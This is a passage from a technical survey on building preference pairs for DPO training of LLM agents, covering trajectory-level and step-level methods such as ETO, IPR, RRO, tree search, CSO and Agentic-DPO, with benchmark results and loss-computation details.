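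Xiong and colleagues built preference pairs from their mathematics agents' own attempts. They divided 60,000 problems into three separate sets and used one in each round. From the 30 attempts at each problem, they first removed those in which the model ignored an error message from the code interpreter but still gave the correct answer, because it had apparently memorised that answer. They then randomly chose a correct and an incorrect attempt for each pair. Each round produced between 15,000 and 20,000 pairs.

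| Accuracy (%) | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.5 | 81.5 | 82.5 | 83.9 |
| MATH | 46.1 | 49.1 | 49.7 | 51.2 |

These scores are for the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. Three other models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gained 2.2 to 4.5 points on GSM8K and 3.5 to 4.8 on MATH. The Gemma model was still improving in its third round, whereas ETO's agents were getting worse in theirs. Two likely reasons are that each round used new problems and that both trajectories in every pair were new. But the tasks and models also differed, and Xiong and colleagues had at least four times as many pairs per round as ETO could build.

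Fewer attempts per problem would have worked almost as well. In the first round, 60% of problems had at least one correct answer in 6 attempts, 83% in 12 and 92.5% in 30. After three rounds, the model trained with 6 attempts per problem scored 82.0% on GSM8K and 49.2% on MATH. With 12 attempts it scored 83.5% and 51.2%, and using 30 added only 0.4 points on GSM8K and nothing on MATH. A trainer whose rollouts take a lot of compute can start with about a dozen, although an agent with a lower success rate would need more.

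Agents can also learn entirely from their own attempts. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a method called PAPRIKA, which trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten groups of text tasks that require gathering information, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship and a customer-service exercise. The model made 20 attempts at most tasks, with sampling settings that encouraged variety. The preferred attempt was the success that took the fewest turns, and the rejected one was chosen at random from the failures and the much slower successes. Even a task that the agent always solved could therefore produce a pair that taught it to use fewer turns.

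PAPRIKA's settings imply that it sampled roughly 250,000 attempts, which yielded 5,260 pairs after filtering. As part of the filtering, another model or a program checked for attempts that the environment had wrongly scored as successes. PAPRIKA first trained the model with SFT on its own successful attempts, then on the pairs with a loss that combined DPO and SFT.

Across the ten task groups, success rates rose by an average of 47% relative to their original level. This figure includes the gain from SFT, so it doesn't show how much the pairs contributed. More surprisingly, some of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar tasks. In one task, the agent has 20 tries to find which of several options gives the best rewards. A model trained only on the other nine groups solved it 62% of the time, up from 42% before training. In the same test with Mastermind, the success rate hardly improved.

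Because sampling was the main bottleneck, Tajwar and colleagues also tried concentrating it on tasks where the agent's attempts varied most. If every attempt at a task goes equally well or badly, there are no better and worse attempts to pair. They measured variation as the standard deviation of the agent's scores divided by the average score. In twenty questions, after three rounds, choosing tasks this way gave a success rate 1.4 points higher than choosing them at random. They acknowledge that the whole approach depends on a starting model that already succeeds within a reasonable number of attempts. For tasks the agent cannot solve, demonstrations remain the obvious source of preferred trajectories.

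### Choosing the rejected side

*Co-Evolving Agents* (Jung, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent learns too little from its ordinary failures. These failures are so unlike the demonstrations that DPO can lower its loss simply by making the demonstrations more likely, and the agent then overfits to a small set of them. A failed attempt that comes close to succeeding should force the agent to learn what separates failure from success.

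A second model, the failure agent, trains alongside the main one to produce near misses. Both start from SFT on the same demonstrations. The failure agent then trains with DPO on pairs of failures from the two agents, with the higher-reward failure preferred. It therefore learns to get closer to success without training on any successes after SFT.

The main agent trains on three kinds of pair: a demonstration against its own attempt, a demonstration against the failure agent's attempt, and a failure by one agent against a failure by the other, with the higher-reward attempt preferred. For pairs that include a demonstration, an extra SFT term keeps the demonstration likely. Pairs of failures omit this term because it would teach the agent to imitate a failed attempt.

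One WebShop request was for a machine-washable curtain of a certain size for less than 60 dollars. In a typical ETO failure, the agent bought an early search result without checking that it was washable, and earned a reward of 0.5. The failure agent visited several product pages and checked the material, size and price, but its purchase earned only 0.75.

The evidence that the failure agent produces better failures is mixed. Jung and colleagues count a failure as a near miss if its reward is above 0.6. With their method, the share of near misses among all attempts rose from 22.7% to 25.0% on WebShop, from 5.4% to 14.1% on ScienceWorld and from 3.2% to 7.5% on InterCodeSQL, where the agent answers questions by querying a database. But other failures also became more common. As a share of failures, near misses fell from 47% to 41% on WebShop, and rose from 22% to 28% on ScienceWorld and from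 8% to 14% on InterCodeSQL.

The main agent improved more than it did with ETO. The table gives average rewards for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with Song and colleagues' original ETO results in the last column.

| Test | SFT | ETO, rerun | With failure agent | ETO, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 59.2 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 67.4 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar | 47.3 | 65.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 |
| ScienceWorld, new | 41.9 | 55.5 | 62.0 | 65.0 |
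| InterCodeSQL | 30.8 | 49.4 | 53.8 | – |

Adding the failure agent raised scores by 3.7 to 6.5 points over the study's rerun of ETO, but none of the results beat the original ETO scores. The comparison with the rerun is fairer because the original set-up was different (the rerun had 1,624 WebShop training tasks instead of 1,938). The failure agent also improved on ETO with a newer model, Qwen3-4B, by 3.3 to 10.3 points.

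A further test replaced the failure agent with a second agent trained with ordinary ETO. This version scored 62.8 on WebShop, about the same as ETO alone, so the benefit did not come just from having a second model. It probably came from the additional failures and the pairs that compare them, but the experiments don't establish that these failures helped because they were close to success. The method also requires training and running two agents.

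A near miss is a problematic rejected trajectory in a whole-trajectory pair because most of its steps are correct. In one ScienceWorld task, the failure agent prepared the soil, planted the seeds and completed the pollination needed to grow a lemon, but got the final action wrong. If the demonstration contains the same steps in the same words, those steps cancel out and the loss concentrates on the final mistake. If the demonstration completes the task differently, the loss lowers the probability of many correct actions. Pairing two failures partly compensates, because the lemon attempt, with a reward of 0.5, is preferred to one that earned 0.25 by planting seeds in water and then waiting.

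Tajwar and colleagues want the preferred and rejected attempts in a pair to differ clearly. They cite earlier work in which DPO performed poorly when the two texts were too similar, and they choose rejected attempts at random, rather than taking the worst, to increase variety. No experiment here varies only how close the rejected attempt came to success, so the disagreement is unresolved. Random choice is a reasonable default because it takes no extra work and still includes some near misses.

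### Keeping only part of each attempt

Zhang and colleagues shorten the attempts before training rather than changing which ones to compare. The failures come from their web agent, the student, and the successes from GPT-4o, the teacher. From the teacher's attempt, they keep the turns to which the student assigns the lowest probability, because it can learn the most from them. From the student's attempt, they keep the turns with the highest probability, because the student is most likely to repeat them. They keep at most three turns from each attempt on MiniWoB and four on TimeWarp.

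In one MiniWoB task, the agent had to use an autocomplete menu to enter text beginning with "Gua" and ending with "uam". The teacher opened the menu, chose "Guam", edited it to "Guaguam" and submitted it. The selection kept the turns that opened the menu and edited the text, and dropped the submission, a step the student could already do. It also kept the student's premature submission of the prefix and malformed entry "Guamau".

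Zhang and colleagues also reduced the number of calls to the teacher, GPT-4o. It could solve only 84 of the 125 MiniWoB tasks, so many calls produced no usable demonstration. Before each call, the system looked up similar tasks that the student had failed and skipped the call if GPT-4o had rarely solved them.

Together, the two measures cut teacher calls by 22.6% and the student's training compute by 52.1% on average. Success rates fell in three of four comparisons, though the paper describes them as comparable.

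| Tasks solved | Full pairs | Fewer teacher calls | Fewer calls and trimmed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB (of 125), DPO | 37.5 | 38.0 | 40.5 |
| MiniWoB (of 125), SimPO | 44.5 | 42.0 | 40.5 |
| TimeWarp (of 150), DPO | 41.0 | 39.5 | 39.0 |
| TimeWarp (of 150), SimPO | 50.0 | 46.0 | 46.0 |

Most of the loss appeared when the system made fewer calls to the teacher. Trimming changed the results by between −1.5 and +2.5 tasks, about as much as they varied between runs, and cut compute by a third to two thirds. On MiniWoB, nearly all of this saving came from the student's failed attempts, because the teacher's attempts averaged only about three turns before trimming. Trimming is therefore a good way to save compute, but there is little evidence that it produces a better agent.

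Trimming does not solve the problem of penalising good steps either. The turns in a failed attempt to which the student assigns the highest probability include routine correct clicks as well as habitual mistakes, because probability reflects how familiar a turn is, not how much harm it did. Trimming also departs from the theory behind the trajectory loss, in which the log-ratios add up to the difference in reward only if the sums include every action. To find out whether a particular step caused a failure, the trainer has to return to that point in the task, try a different action and see how the attempt ends.

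## Building preference pairs at single steps

A step-level preference pair consists of two actions that the agent could take from the same state, with the same history. In the hair-treatment purchase, the state could be the product page, reached by a search and a click. The preferred action selects the "3pcs" option and the rejected one buys immediately. The loss is the DPO loss for a single action, with the whole history as the prompt, so training on this pair does not penalise the search or the click.

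Pairs of single actions are hard to label because environments usually score whole attempts and seldom individual actions. In the theory behind DPO, an action's log-ratio reflects how much the action improves the agent's prospects, so a correct label ranks the two actions by how well the task would go if the agent acted optimally afterwards. Nobody can observe this, and the methods below differ mainly in how they estimate it. The results below come from training models with at most 9 billion parameters.

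### An early warning

Song and colleagues tried step-level pairs on WebShop as a variant of ETO. They replayed the first few actions of a demonstration, then let the agent finish the task. If the agent's run received a lower reward than the demonstration, they labelled the demonstrated action at the takeover point as preferred and the agent's as rejected. If it received a higher reward, they reversed the labels.

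| Pairs | Learning rate | β | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | – | 63.1 |
| Whole trajectories | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 67.4 |
| Single steps | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| Single steps | 0.0000001 | 0.5 | 62.8 |
| Both kinds | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 64.3 |

Training on step-level pairs with the settings that worked for whole trajectories left the agent with less than half the reward of the untuned model, which scored 17.9. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth and raising β fivefold brought the score back to 62.8. That is almost exactly the SFT score, so the new settings may have just kept training from changing the model much.

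Song and colleagues suspect that final rewards gave a poor estimate of each action's quality. This is plausible because the reward for the demonstrated action also depended on the demonstrator's later steps, and the reward for the agent's action depended on the agent's own later mistakes. If the agent's action is as good as the demonstrated one, but the agent later makes a mistake in two thirds of its runs, then two thirds of these good actions are labelled as worse. Early actions are mislabelled most often, because more steps remain in which the agent can make a mistake.

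The number of updates may also have contributed. WebShop demonstrations average 4.9 steps, so 1,938 tasks could yield about 9,500 step-level pairs per round, nearly five times as many as whole-trajectory pairs.

### Scoring actions by repeated rollouts

A fairer way to compare actions is to have the same agent finish the task several times after each one and use the average final reward as the action's score. Automatic labels for process reward models are made in a similar way. Iterative step-level process refinement (IPR), which Weimin Xiong and others introduced in 2024, uses such scores. It pairs a preferred step from a successful trajectory with an inferior step by the agent, and trains on these pairs with DPO.

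In *RRO*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, with both ETO and IPR, and IPR did clearly better. The average reward on WebShop was 48.9 after SFT, 52.3 with ETO and 61.4 with IPR. On InterCodeSQL, the database benchmark, the scores were 45.3, 47.1 and 52.4. But sampling more trajectories did not always help. IPR's InterCodeSQL score peaked with three sampled trajectories and fell to 42.5 with five, below the SFT score.

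The main drawback is the amount of computation required, because a few rollouts give a noisy ranking. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time after one action and 40% of the time after another. With one rollout per action, the results differ in 52% of cases, and 31% of the resulting pairs are in the wrong order. The share in the wrong order falls to 23% with four rollouts per action and to about 10% with sixteen. Running sixteen rollouts for each of two actions at every step of a fourteen-step task requires 448 partial rollouts.

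A trainer can reduce the noise by keeping only pairs with a large gap in scores. Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, do this for models that solve mathematics, science and logic problems through long chains of reasoning. They keep a pair only if the logarithms of the two estimated success rates differ by more than 0.4, which means the better step's rate must be at least about 1.5 times the other's. If the rates are simple counts from eight rollouts, 3 successes against 2 would pass this test, but that gap could easily be luck, so a minimum number of rollouts matters as much as the threshold.

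They also saved compute by using a 1.5-billion-parameter model for most of the rollouts. It ran much faster than an 8-billion-parameter model and was about as accurate at estimating whether a partial solution would succeed. On the hardest benchmarks, where the small model was far weaker, they went back to the model they were training. Using a smaller model would save less time for an agent that spends most of its time loading pages or running tests.

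Even perfectly measured scores reflect how well the current agent does after each action, while the theory uses how well an optimal agent would do. If the agent gets confused by long product descriptions, opening one may lower its success rate, although a more capable agent would benefit from reading it. Training on a pair that marks opening the description as the worse action would teach the agent to avoid a useful page. The scores can change as the agent improves, which is a reason to collect new pairs in each round.

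### Stopping when the score rises

Wang, Yang and colleagues propose reward rising optimisation (RRO), which reduces the number of actions to score. The agent first completes part of a task, and rollouts score its latest action. The agent then proposes candidates for the next action one at a time, scoring each with further rollouts, until one scores at least as high as the previous action. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred action and the lowest-scoring one the rejected action.

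Such a candidate always exists if the scores are exact. The success rate after one action is the average of the success rates after the possible next actions, weighted by how often the agent chooses them, and at least one of those rates must equal or exceed the average. Suppose the agent opens a product page. It then buys at once 60% of the time, which succeeds in 20% of cases, and chooses the colour first 40% of the time, which succeeds in 70%. The score for opening the page is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.4. Only choosing the colour scores higher than this, so sampling continues until the agent does so.

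| Method (Gemma-2-2B) | WebShop reward | WebShop samples | InterCodeSQL reward | InterCodeSQL samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.9 | 0 | 45.3 | 0 |
| ETO | 52.3 | 1 | 47.1 | 1 |
| IPR | 61.4 | 4 | 52.4 | 3 |
| Five candidates at every step | 61.2 | 5 | 54.7 | 5 |
| RRO | 62.9 | 1.86 | 55.1 | 1.64 |

RRO's rewards are only 0.4 to 1.7 points higher than those from trying five candidates every time, so its main advantage is that it tries fewer candidates. The candidate counts exclude the rollouts used to score each candidate, which multiply the computation both methods need.

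The stopping rule can also leave a step without a preference pair. When the agent chooses the colour on its first try, as it does 40% of the time in the example, sampling stops with one candidate and there is nothing to reject. An average of 1.64 candidates on InterCodeSQL implies that this happened at more than a third of steps. It also happens in hopeless states, where the previous action scored zero and any candidate matches that score. Those steps may not need a pair, but a trainer who wants one at a promising step should draw at least two candidates.

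### Pairs from search trees

Using each rollout to score only one action wastes information. A search tree keeps the results of all rollouts. Each node is a state, each branch is an action, and the result of each rollout updates every node it passed through.

Monte Carlo tree search, the version that Zhai, Yang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, use, repeats four operations. It follows promising branches to the edge of the tree, adds several new actions there, runs the agent from them to the end of the task, and averages the result into every state along the way. To choose a branch, it compares

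V(s) + √(η × ln N(parent) / N(s)),

where V is the average result so far, N counts visits and η sets how strongly the search favours rarely visited states. Suppose the search has visited a results page ten times. One product led to an average reward of 0.5 over eight visits and another to 0.3 over two. With η at 1, the values are 1.04 and 1.37, so the search tries the second product again before dismissing it.

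After up to 30 repetitions, Zhai and colleagues take the best trajectory in the tree. At each step, they pair the trajectory's action, as the preferred action, with the available alternative that has the lowest average result. They use these pairs to train a separate 1.3-billion-parameter model and leave the agent unchanged. During a task, the agent proposes five actions at each step, and the small model's log-ratio is the score used to choose among them.

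The scoring model raised the WebShop reward of an agent based on Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, from 0.30 to 0.61. Training the agent itself with ETO gave 0.53. The scoring model also raised GPT-4o-mini's reward from 0.49 to 0.64, although it was trained on pairs from the much weaker Phi-3-mini.

Zhai and colleagues also compared the two kinds of pair directly. Training the scoring model on whole trajectories instead of single steps lowered the reward from 0.61 to 0.50. The step-level version scored 0.08 higher with three proposed actions per step and 0.12 higher with seven. The test had only 100 tasks, and choosing among proposed actions may suit step-level training especially well. Still, the comparison suggests that ETO's poor result came from its labels and settings rather than from using single steps.

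The scoring model ranked 83% of held-out pairs correctly on WebShop and 67% on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several searches. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to HotPotQA's pass-or-fail reward and to the search stopping at the first correct answer, which leaves little evidence about the other branches.

Tree search can also supply pairs for the agent itself. Agent Q, which Pranav Putta and others introduced in 2024, combines search on websites with a language model's ranking of proposed actions, then trains the web agent with DPO. But the search must be able to return to earlier states, which is easy in a simulated shop but impossible after an agent has sent an email.

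### Failed branches in existing demonstrations

Some demonstrations already contain a search tree. In ToolBench, a collection of tasks involving more than 16,000 online services, ChatGPT searched for each solution, backing up and trying something else whenever it gave up on a path. Earlier training had used only the successful paths. In *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the abandoned branches to build preference pairs.

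Wherever a successful path has a side branch, the action that continues the path is preferred to the one that starts the branch. In one task, the user wants a product's details, reviews and current offers. After ChatGPT has fetched the details and reviews, the preferred action is to request the offers, and the rejected action is to request the details again. About 42,000 trees gave 69,393 pairs without any new rollouts.

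Chen, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with SFT and then with DPO on 8,202 of these pairs. The share of tasks on which the model gave an answer rose from 53% to 65% overall, and from 35% to 61% on the hardest group. The average number of steps fell from 32.1 to 22.6 because the agent explored fewer useless branches. Three other 7-billion-parameter models gained 8 to 18 points. More data did not help. A run with about 41,000 pairs and four times as much SFT data reached only 36% on the hardest group.

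The headline figure overstates the improvement, because any final answer counts as a pass unless it contains words such as "sorry". When GPT-3.5 judged whether the answer resolved the request, the gain shrank to 7 points with one version of the judge (from 29% to 36%) and 3 points with another (from 50% to 53%). The pairs probably did improve the agent, but part of the original gain came from the agent giving an answer more often.

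Nobody checked whether the rejected actions were bad. ChatGPT may have chosen a sensible service and then made a mistake two calls later, so that the pair penalises the sensible choice. The search order also biases the pairs. The search stops once it finds an answer, so the preferred action is always the last one tried at its node, and by then ChatGPT had been prompted to do something different from its earlier attempts. Chen, Wang and colleagues removed those prompts from the training text, but the preferred actions may still tend to be less obvious choices. The researchers argue that step-level pairs suit this kind of search better than whole paths, but report no results for whole paths.

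### Groups of actions

A single decision sometimes takes several actions to carry out. Setting a price filter, for instance, might require opening a menu, typing a number and pressing a button. Hierarchical preference learning, which Heyang Gao and others proposed in 2025, divides demonstrations into groups of related actions and contrasts each group with a worse one. It combines these pairs with step-level and whole-trajectory pairs.

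The loss for a group sums the log-ratios of its actions, as it does for a whole trajectory. But a group ends before the task does, so a correct label must still account for the state each group leaves behind. That state may be easier to judge than the effect of one click. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' study of desktop tasks, AI judges were much better at recognising a completed subgoal than at deciding whether a step had made progress.

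### Critical step optimisation

Most steps in a failed attempt are harmless, so scoring all of them by rollouts wastes effort. Critical step optimisation (CSO), from Li, Zeng and colleagues, looks for steps where a different action would have rescued the attempt. It starts from an agent that has gone through SFT and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the agent on the training tasks and keep the failures.
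2. At each step of a failed attempt, have a stronger model propose five alternative actions.
3. Have an AI judge score the agent's action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. Keep the step if the agent's action scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
4. Replace the agent's action with each high-scoring alternative in turn, and let the agent itself finish the task.
5. If the new attempt succeeds, record a pair in which the alternative is preferred to the agent's original action.
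6. Train the agent on the pairs with DPO, then repeat with fresh failures, using the latest agent as the reference policy.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet both proposed and judged the actions. When judging, it was told to give most weight to whether an action's code was correct and whether it served the task. The main difference from ETO's step-wise variant is that the agent has to finish the task. This removes strong first actions that the agent cannot follow up, which are useless for training.

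The agent was an 8-billion-parameter model that could search the web, read files and write code. Li, Zeng and colleagues tested it on the 103 text-only questions in GAIA and on 100 questions from XBench-DeepSearch, which require long web searches. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Method | GAIA, text only (%) | XBench-DeepSearch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 35.9 | 23.0 |
| RFT | 34.9 | 20.0 |
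| ETO | 38.9 | 22.0 |
| AI judge's score at every step | 38.9 | 25.0 |
| IPR | 44.6 | 24.0 |
| CSO | 49.5 | 29.0 |

On GAIA, CSO answered about 14 more questions correctly than SFT and about 5 more than IPR. The lead over IPR is much less certain, both because it is smaller and because Li, Zeng and colleagues implemented IPR themselves. Pairs based on the judge's scores alone helped only on GAIA's easiest questions, which suggests that the judge was less reliable on harder ones.

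#### Fewer pairs, tested by results

Checking the alternatives by running them mattered more than the number of pairs. CSO scored higher on GAIA with 671 checked pairs (49.5%) than with 4,126 unchecked ones (43.6%). If both versions started from the same choices, about five in six of the alternatives that the judge approved never led to a success. Some were probably good actions that the agent failed to follow through on.

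The judge mainly saved effort. When Li, Zeng and colleagues tested alternatives without the judge's selection, they got 1,967 pairs and almost the same score, 48.5%. Loosening the judge's two thresholds to 0.50 and 0.60 also gave 48.5%.

The score also depended on which model produced each action. Preferring the stronger model's successful action to the agent's own failed one gave the best result. Taking both actions from the stronger model lowered the score to 46.6%, probably because the agent was not inclined to make the stronger model's mistakes. Taking both from the agent gave 42.7%, still well above SFT, so the method can help even without a stronger model. Weaker helper models also improved on SFT, though by less. On GAIA's 39 easiest questions, SFT scored 46.2%, and CSO scored 53.8% with GPT-4.1 as the helper, 56.4% with the open model Qwen3-235B and 61.5% with Claude.

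The study estimates that a round of data collection for CSO takes about 168 million tokens beyond the agent's initial attempts, more than judging every step but less than ETO with new demonstrations. The estimate includes the judging and the test runs but not the five proposals at every step, so the true figure is probably higher.

#### What counts as a rescue

A successful alternative does not prove that the original action caused the failure. The agent's choices and the web's responses vary, so the agent might have succeeded on a second try with the same action. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success from some state, whatever it does next. If it tries five alternatives, at least one succeeds in 41% of cases, and CSO records a critical step where none exists. The judge's filter should remove many of these false positives. A more direct safeguard would be to rerun the original action as often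 as the alternatives and keep the pair only if the alternatives do better. This would add rollouts, but only at the few steps that pass the judge.

Li, Zeng and colleagues took a sample of the steps that the judge had picked out and classified the error in each. Poor choices of tool or search query made up 26%, and faulty reasoning or calculation another 25%. In 13% of the steps the agent misread the task, and in 12% it failed to extract information it had already found. The rest were miscellaneous.

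#### Several rounds

Gains from step-level pairs also seem to last longer when training is repeated. Li, Zeng and colleagues compared three methods over several rounds on GAIA's easiest questions. ETO improved at first, then dropped below the SFT score of 46.2% by the third round, much as it had in Song and colleagues' experiments. IPR reached 56.4% and CSO 61.5% in the second round, and both kept those scores in the third.

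They attribute ETO's decline to the penalty it puts on every step of a failed attempt, which gradually makes the agent unlearn correct behaviour. This fits the pattern, but ETO also reuses the same demonstrations as preferred actions in every round, whereas CSO finds new alternatives for new failures. CSO and IPR differ by only two answers out of 39. ETO's fall below its starting point is more informative because it has now appeared with different models and tasks.

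### Agentic-DPO

All the methods so far need rollouts, either during training or, for ToolBench, when the demonstrations were collected. Agentic-DPO, from Chen and Yuille, needs only ordinary demonstrations and the model. At each demonstrated step, the agent reads the history and proposes four actions without carrying any out. A program discards proposals that it cannot parse or that are equivalent to the demonstrated action, such as the same tool call with its arguments reordered. The demonstrated action is always the preferred one, and the rejected action is the remaining proposal to which the agent gives the highest probability. If no proposal remains, the step produces no pair.

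Suppose the next step in a customer-service demonstration is to look up a customer by name and postcode. Of the agent's four proposed actions, two are the same lookup, one is garbled, and one requests an order's details before identifying the customer. Only the last can serve as the rejected action. Training then discourages a mistake that the agent was likely to make and the demonstration does not show.

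The procedure starts with SFT, which also produces the frozen reference policy. Chen and Yuille then ran five rounds of preference training and drew new proposals from the current agent at the start of each. They added an SFT term to the loss and presented the examples in several formats, so that the agent would not learn to prefer a particular notation. The table gives averages over three runs with Qwen3.5 models.

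| Model size | Method | StableToolBench (%) | τ-bench retail (%) | Mind2Web (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | SFT | 57.1 | 18.0 | 35.4 |
| 2 billion | ETO | 85.3 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
| 2 billion | Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 35.2 | 52.3 |
| 4 billion | SFT | 65.2 | 20.4 | 38.6 |
| 4 billion | ETO | 88.5 | 32.6 | 50.5 |
| 4 billion | Agentic-DPO | 91.3 | 38.5 | 54.5 |
| 9 billion | SFT | 78.5 | 21.7 | 45.6 |
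| 9 billion | ETO | 92.5 | 20.9 | 56.8 |
| 9 billion | Agentic-DPO | 94.1 | 41.4 | 64.4 |

Agentic-DPO beat SFT and ETO on every benchmark at every size. Much of its lead over plain SFT on StableToolBench comes from the reformatted examples, since SFT with those examples already scored 83.4% at the smallest size. Reformatting explains little of the lead on τ-bench, since the 9-billion-parameter model scored 23.8% with reformatted SFT and 41.4% with the full method. Some leads over ETO are less certain. The 4-billion-parameter model's Mind2Web score had a standard deviation of 9 points across runs, more than twice its lead. ETO's τ-bench score with the largest model varied even more, by 11.8 points.

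The gains carried over to a different set of tools. Chen and Yuille trained the 9-billion-parameter model on one collection of tool-use examples and tested it on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. On the benchmark's questions from real users, SFT lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 51.5%, while Agentic-DPO raised it slightly, to 57.2%.

The method needs little data or sampling. Trained on a quarter of the StableToolBench demonstrations, it matched reformatted SFT trained on all of them, and proposing more than four actions per step brought little further improvement. The smallest model improved over several rounds and then began to overfit, while the largest reached its best score after one round.

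#### Alternatives that nobody tests

The method saves rollouts by assuming that any action that differs from the demonstrated one is worse. The program that compares actions can detect the same decision in different words, but not a different decision that would have worked equally well. If an agent reads the product description before choosing a colour, for example, training would make this harmless step less likely. The problem may grow as the agent improves, because its most probable alternative is then more likely to be a good one.

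Two of the three benchmarks would hardly reveal whether an agent has learned to avoid valid alternatives. Mind2Web counts a step as correct if it matches what a person did, and Chen and Yuille describe a similar exact-match test for single tool calls. τ-bench is better evidence because it scores the result of the whole conversation. The gains over SFT on τ-bench were between 17 and 20 points.

Chen and Yuille point out a different limit, which is that Agentic-DPO learns only at states the demonstrations visit. If the agent makes a mistake and reaches a state they don't cover, no pair shows it what to do next. One of their reformattings inserts an invented mistake and its correction into the history, which gives the agent some practice in unusual situations. But the invented mistakes are not the agent's own, and the environment never produced their consequences. CSO instead trains at states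 from the agent's own failures, so it can teach recovery, but it needs an environment that can resume from the middle of a task.

### Matching the method to the environment

The choice of method often depends on whether the agent can return to an earlier state. Li, Zeng and colleagues had to extend their agent's software so that it could continue from any intermediate state, and on a live website the page may have changed by the time the agent returns. If the environment can return to earlier states and a reliable test can check the result, CSO has the best evidence for hard search tasks. Otherwise, Agentic-DPO is the more practical starting point, provided the demonstrations cover the important decisions and those decisions usually have one clearly correct action. A trainer whose demonstrations record abandoned branches can use them with almost no extra work, but should first read a sample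 of the rejected actions.

In the table, the alternative is the action that departs from the original trajectory, whether it ends up preferred or rejected.

| Method | Who proposes the alternative | Who or what judges it | New rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, step-wise | The agent | Final reward of a single run | One per step |
| IPR | The agent | Average final reward of several runs | Several per step |
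| RRO | The agent | Average final reward of several runs | Several per candidate, with fewer candidates |
| Tree search | The agent | Average result of the runs through each branch | Many per task |
| Tool-use trees | ChatGPT, while making the demonstration | Whether the action lies on the successful path | None |
| CSO | A stronger model | An AI judge, then the result when the agent finishes the task | Only for alternatives that the judge approves |
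| Agentic-DPO | The agent | Nobody, since the demonstrated action always wins | None |

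## Computing the loss over long trajectories

The loss is the same for single-step and whole-trajectory pairs. It is easy to compute for one action, but a trajectory of twenty actions is harder to handle because the text may not fit in memory and the sum of log-ratios depends on how many steps the agent took as well as which actions it chose.

### One update

Suppose two attempts at the sneaker purchase begin with the same search and open the same product. The preferred attempt then chooses the colour and buys, while the rejected one buys at once. An update on this pair has seven steps:

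1. Join each attempt into one sequence of tokens and mark the tokens the agent wrote, including its reasoning.
2. Run the current policy over both sequences and record the log-probability of each marked token.
3. Do the same with the reference policy.
4. Add up the log-probabilities for each attempt under each model, which gives four totals.
5. For each attempt, subtract the reference policy's total from the current policy's. Then subtract the rejected attempt's result from the preferred attempt's. Call this difference m.
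6. Multiply m by β and compute the loss, −log σ(βm).
7. Average the loss over the batch, differentiate it with respect to the current policy's parameters and adjust them.

Partway through training, the log-probabilities might look like this.

| Action | Preferred, policy | Preferred, reference | Rejected, policy | Rejected, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | −6.1 | −6.0 | −6.1 | −6.0 |
| Open the product | −2.9 | −3.0 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
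| Choose the colour | −1.1 | −1.6 | – | – |
| Buy | −0.4 | −0.4 | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| Total | −10.5 | −11.0 | −10.3 | −9.5 |

The preferred attempt's log-ratio is 0.5 and the rejected attempt's is −0.8, so the difference m is 1.3. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.63, down from 0.69 at the start of training.

The totals include only the agent's tokens. The environment's probabilities for the observations cancel, but the language model also assigns probabilities to observed text, such as a web page, and these change during training. Xiong and colleagues point out that some earlier methods treated tool output as if the model had written it. The loss can then fall because the policy gets better at predicting the pages in preferred attempts, which does not improve its choices.

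Before the first update the two models are identical, so every pair should have a loss of 0.693. Any other value means the models differ or are receiving different text. This check can't detect a wrong mask, because applying the same wrong mask to both models still gives a log-ratio of zero. The only reliable test of the mask is to print the tokens it marks and read them.

Rounding can also cause errors. Many trainers run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only every fourth whole number between 512 and 1,024. A total near −1,000 could therefore be off by 2, which is more than the difference of 1.3 in the example. Adding up the log-probabilities in 32-bit numbers avoids this.

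### What to store and what fits in memory

A frozen reference policy always gives the same totals for a pair, so the trainer can compute them once, store two numbers per pair and remove the reference from memory. Zhang and colleagues count 8 units of computation per token and parameter for DPO, including 2 for the reference policy's pass. Over three passes through the pairs, as in ETO, storing the totals would reduce the computation from 24 units to 20.

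The saving in memory often matters more. A 3-billion-parameter model takes up about 6 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, and the reference model is a second copy. Zhang and colleagues ran and trained the agent on one consumer graphics card and kept the reference in the computer's main memory. Storing totals would not have saved them computation, because they used each pair for a single update and then replaced the reference.

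Stored totals are valid only for the exact text they were computed from. Chen and Yuille randomly choose one of four formats for each example at each update, so they would need a separate set of totals for each format. Storing one number per step instead of a total lets a trainer change the step weights later.

Long trajectories also take up memory during the backward pass, which needs intermediate results for every token the model has processed. Masking does not reduce this, because the model still has to process the observations. It can save memory at the output layer, where the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary at each position. With 7,000 positions and a vocabulary of 150,000, these scores take up 4.2 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. Only the positions that predict the agent's own tokens need scores, so if the agent wrote a tenth of the text, the scores take up only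 0.42 gigabytes.

A trainer can also process the two attempts separately, because the gradient of the loss is the difference between the gradients of their log-probabilities, multiplied by a weight that depends only on m. The trainer first computes m without storing intermediate results, then runs a forward and backward pass on one attempt at a time. For attempts of similar length, this roughly halves the memory needed for intermediate results, but it requires an extra forward pass on each attempt.

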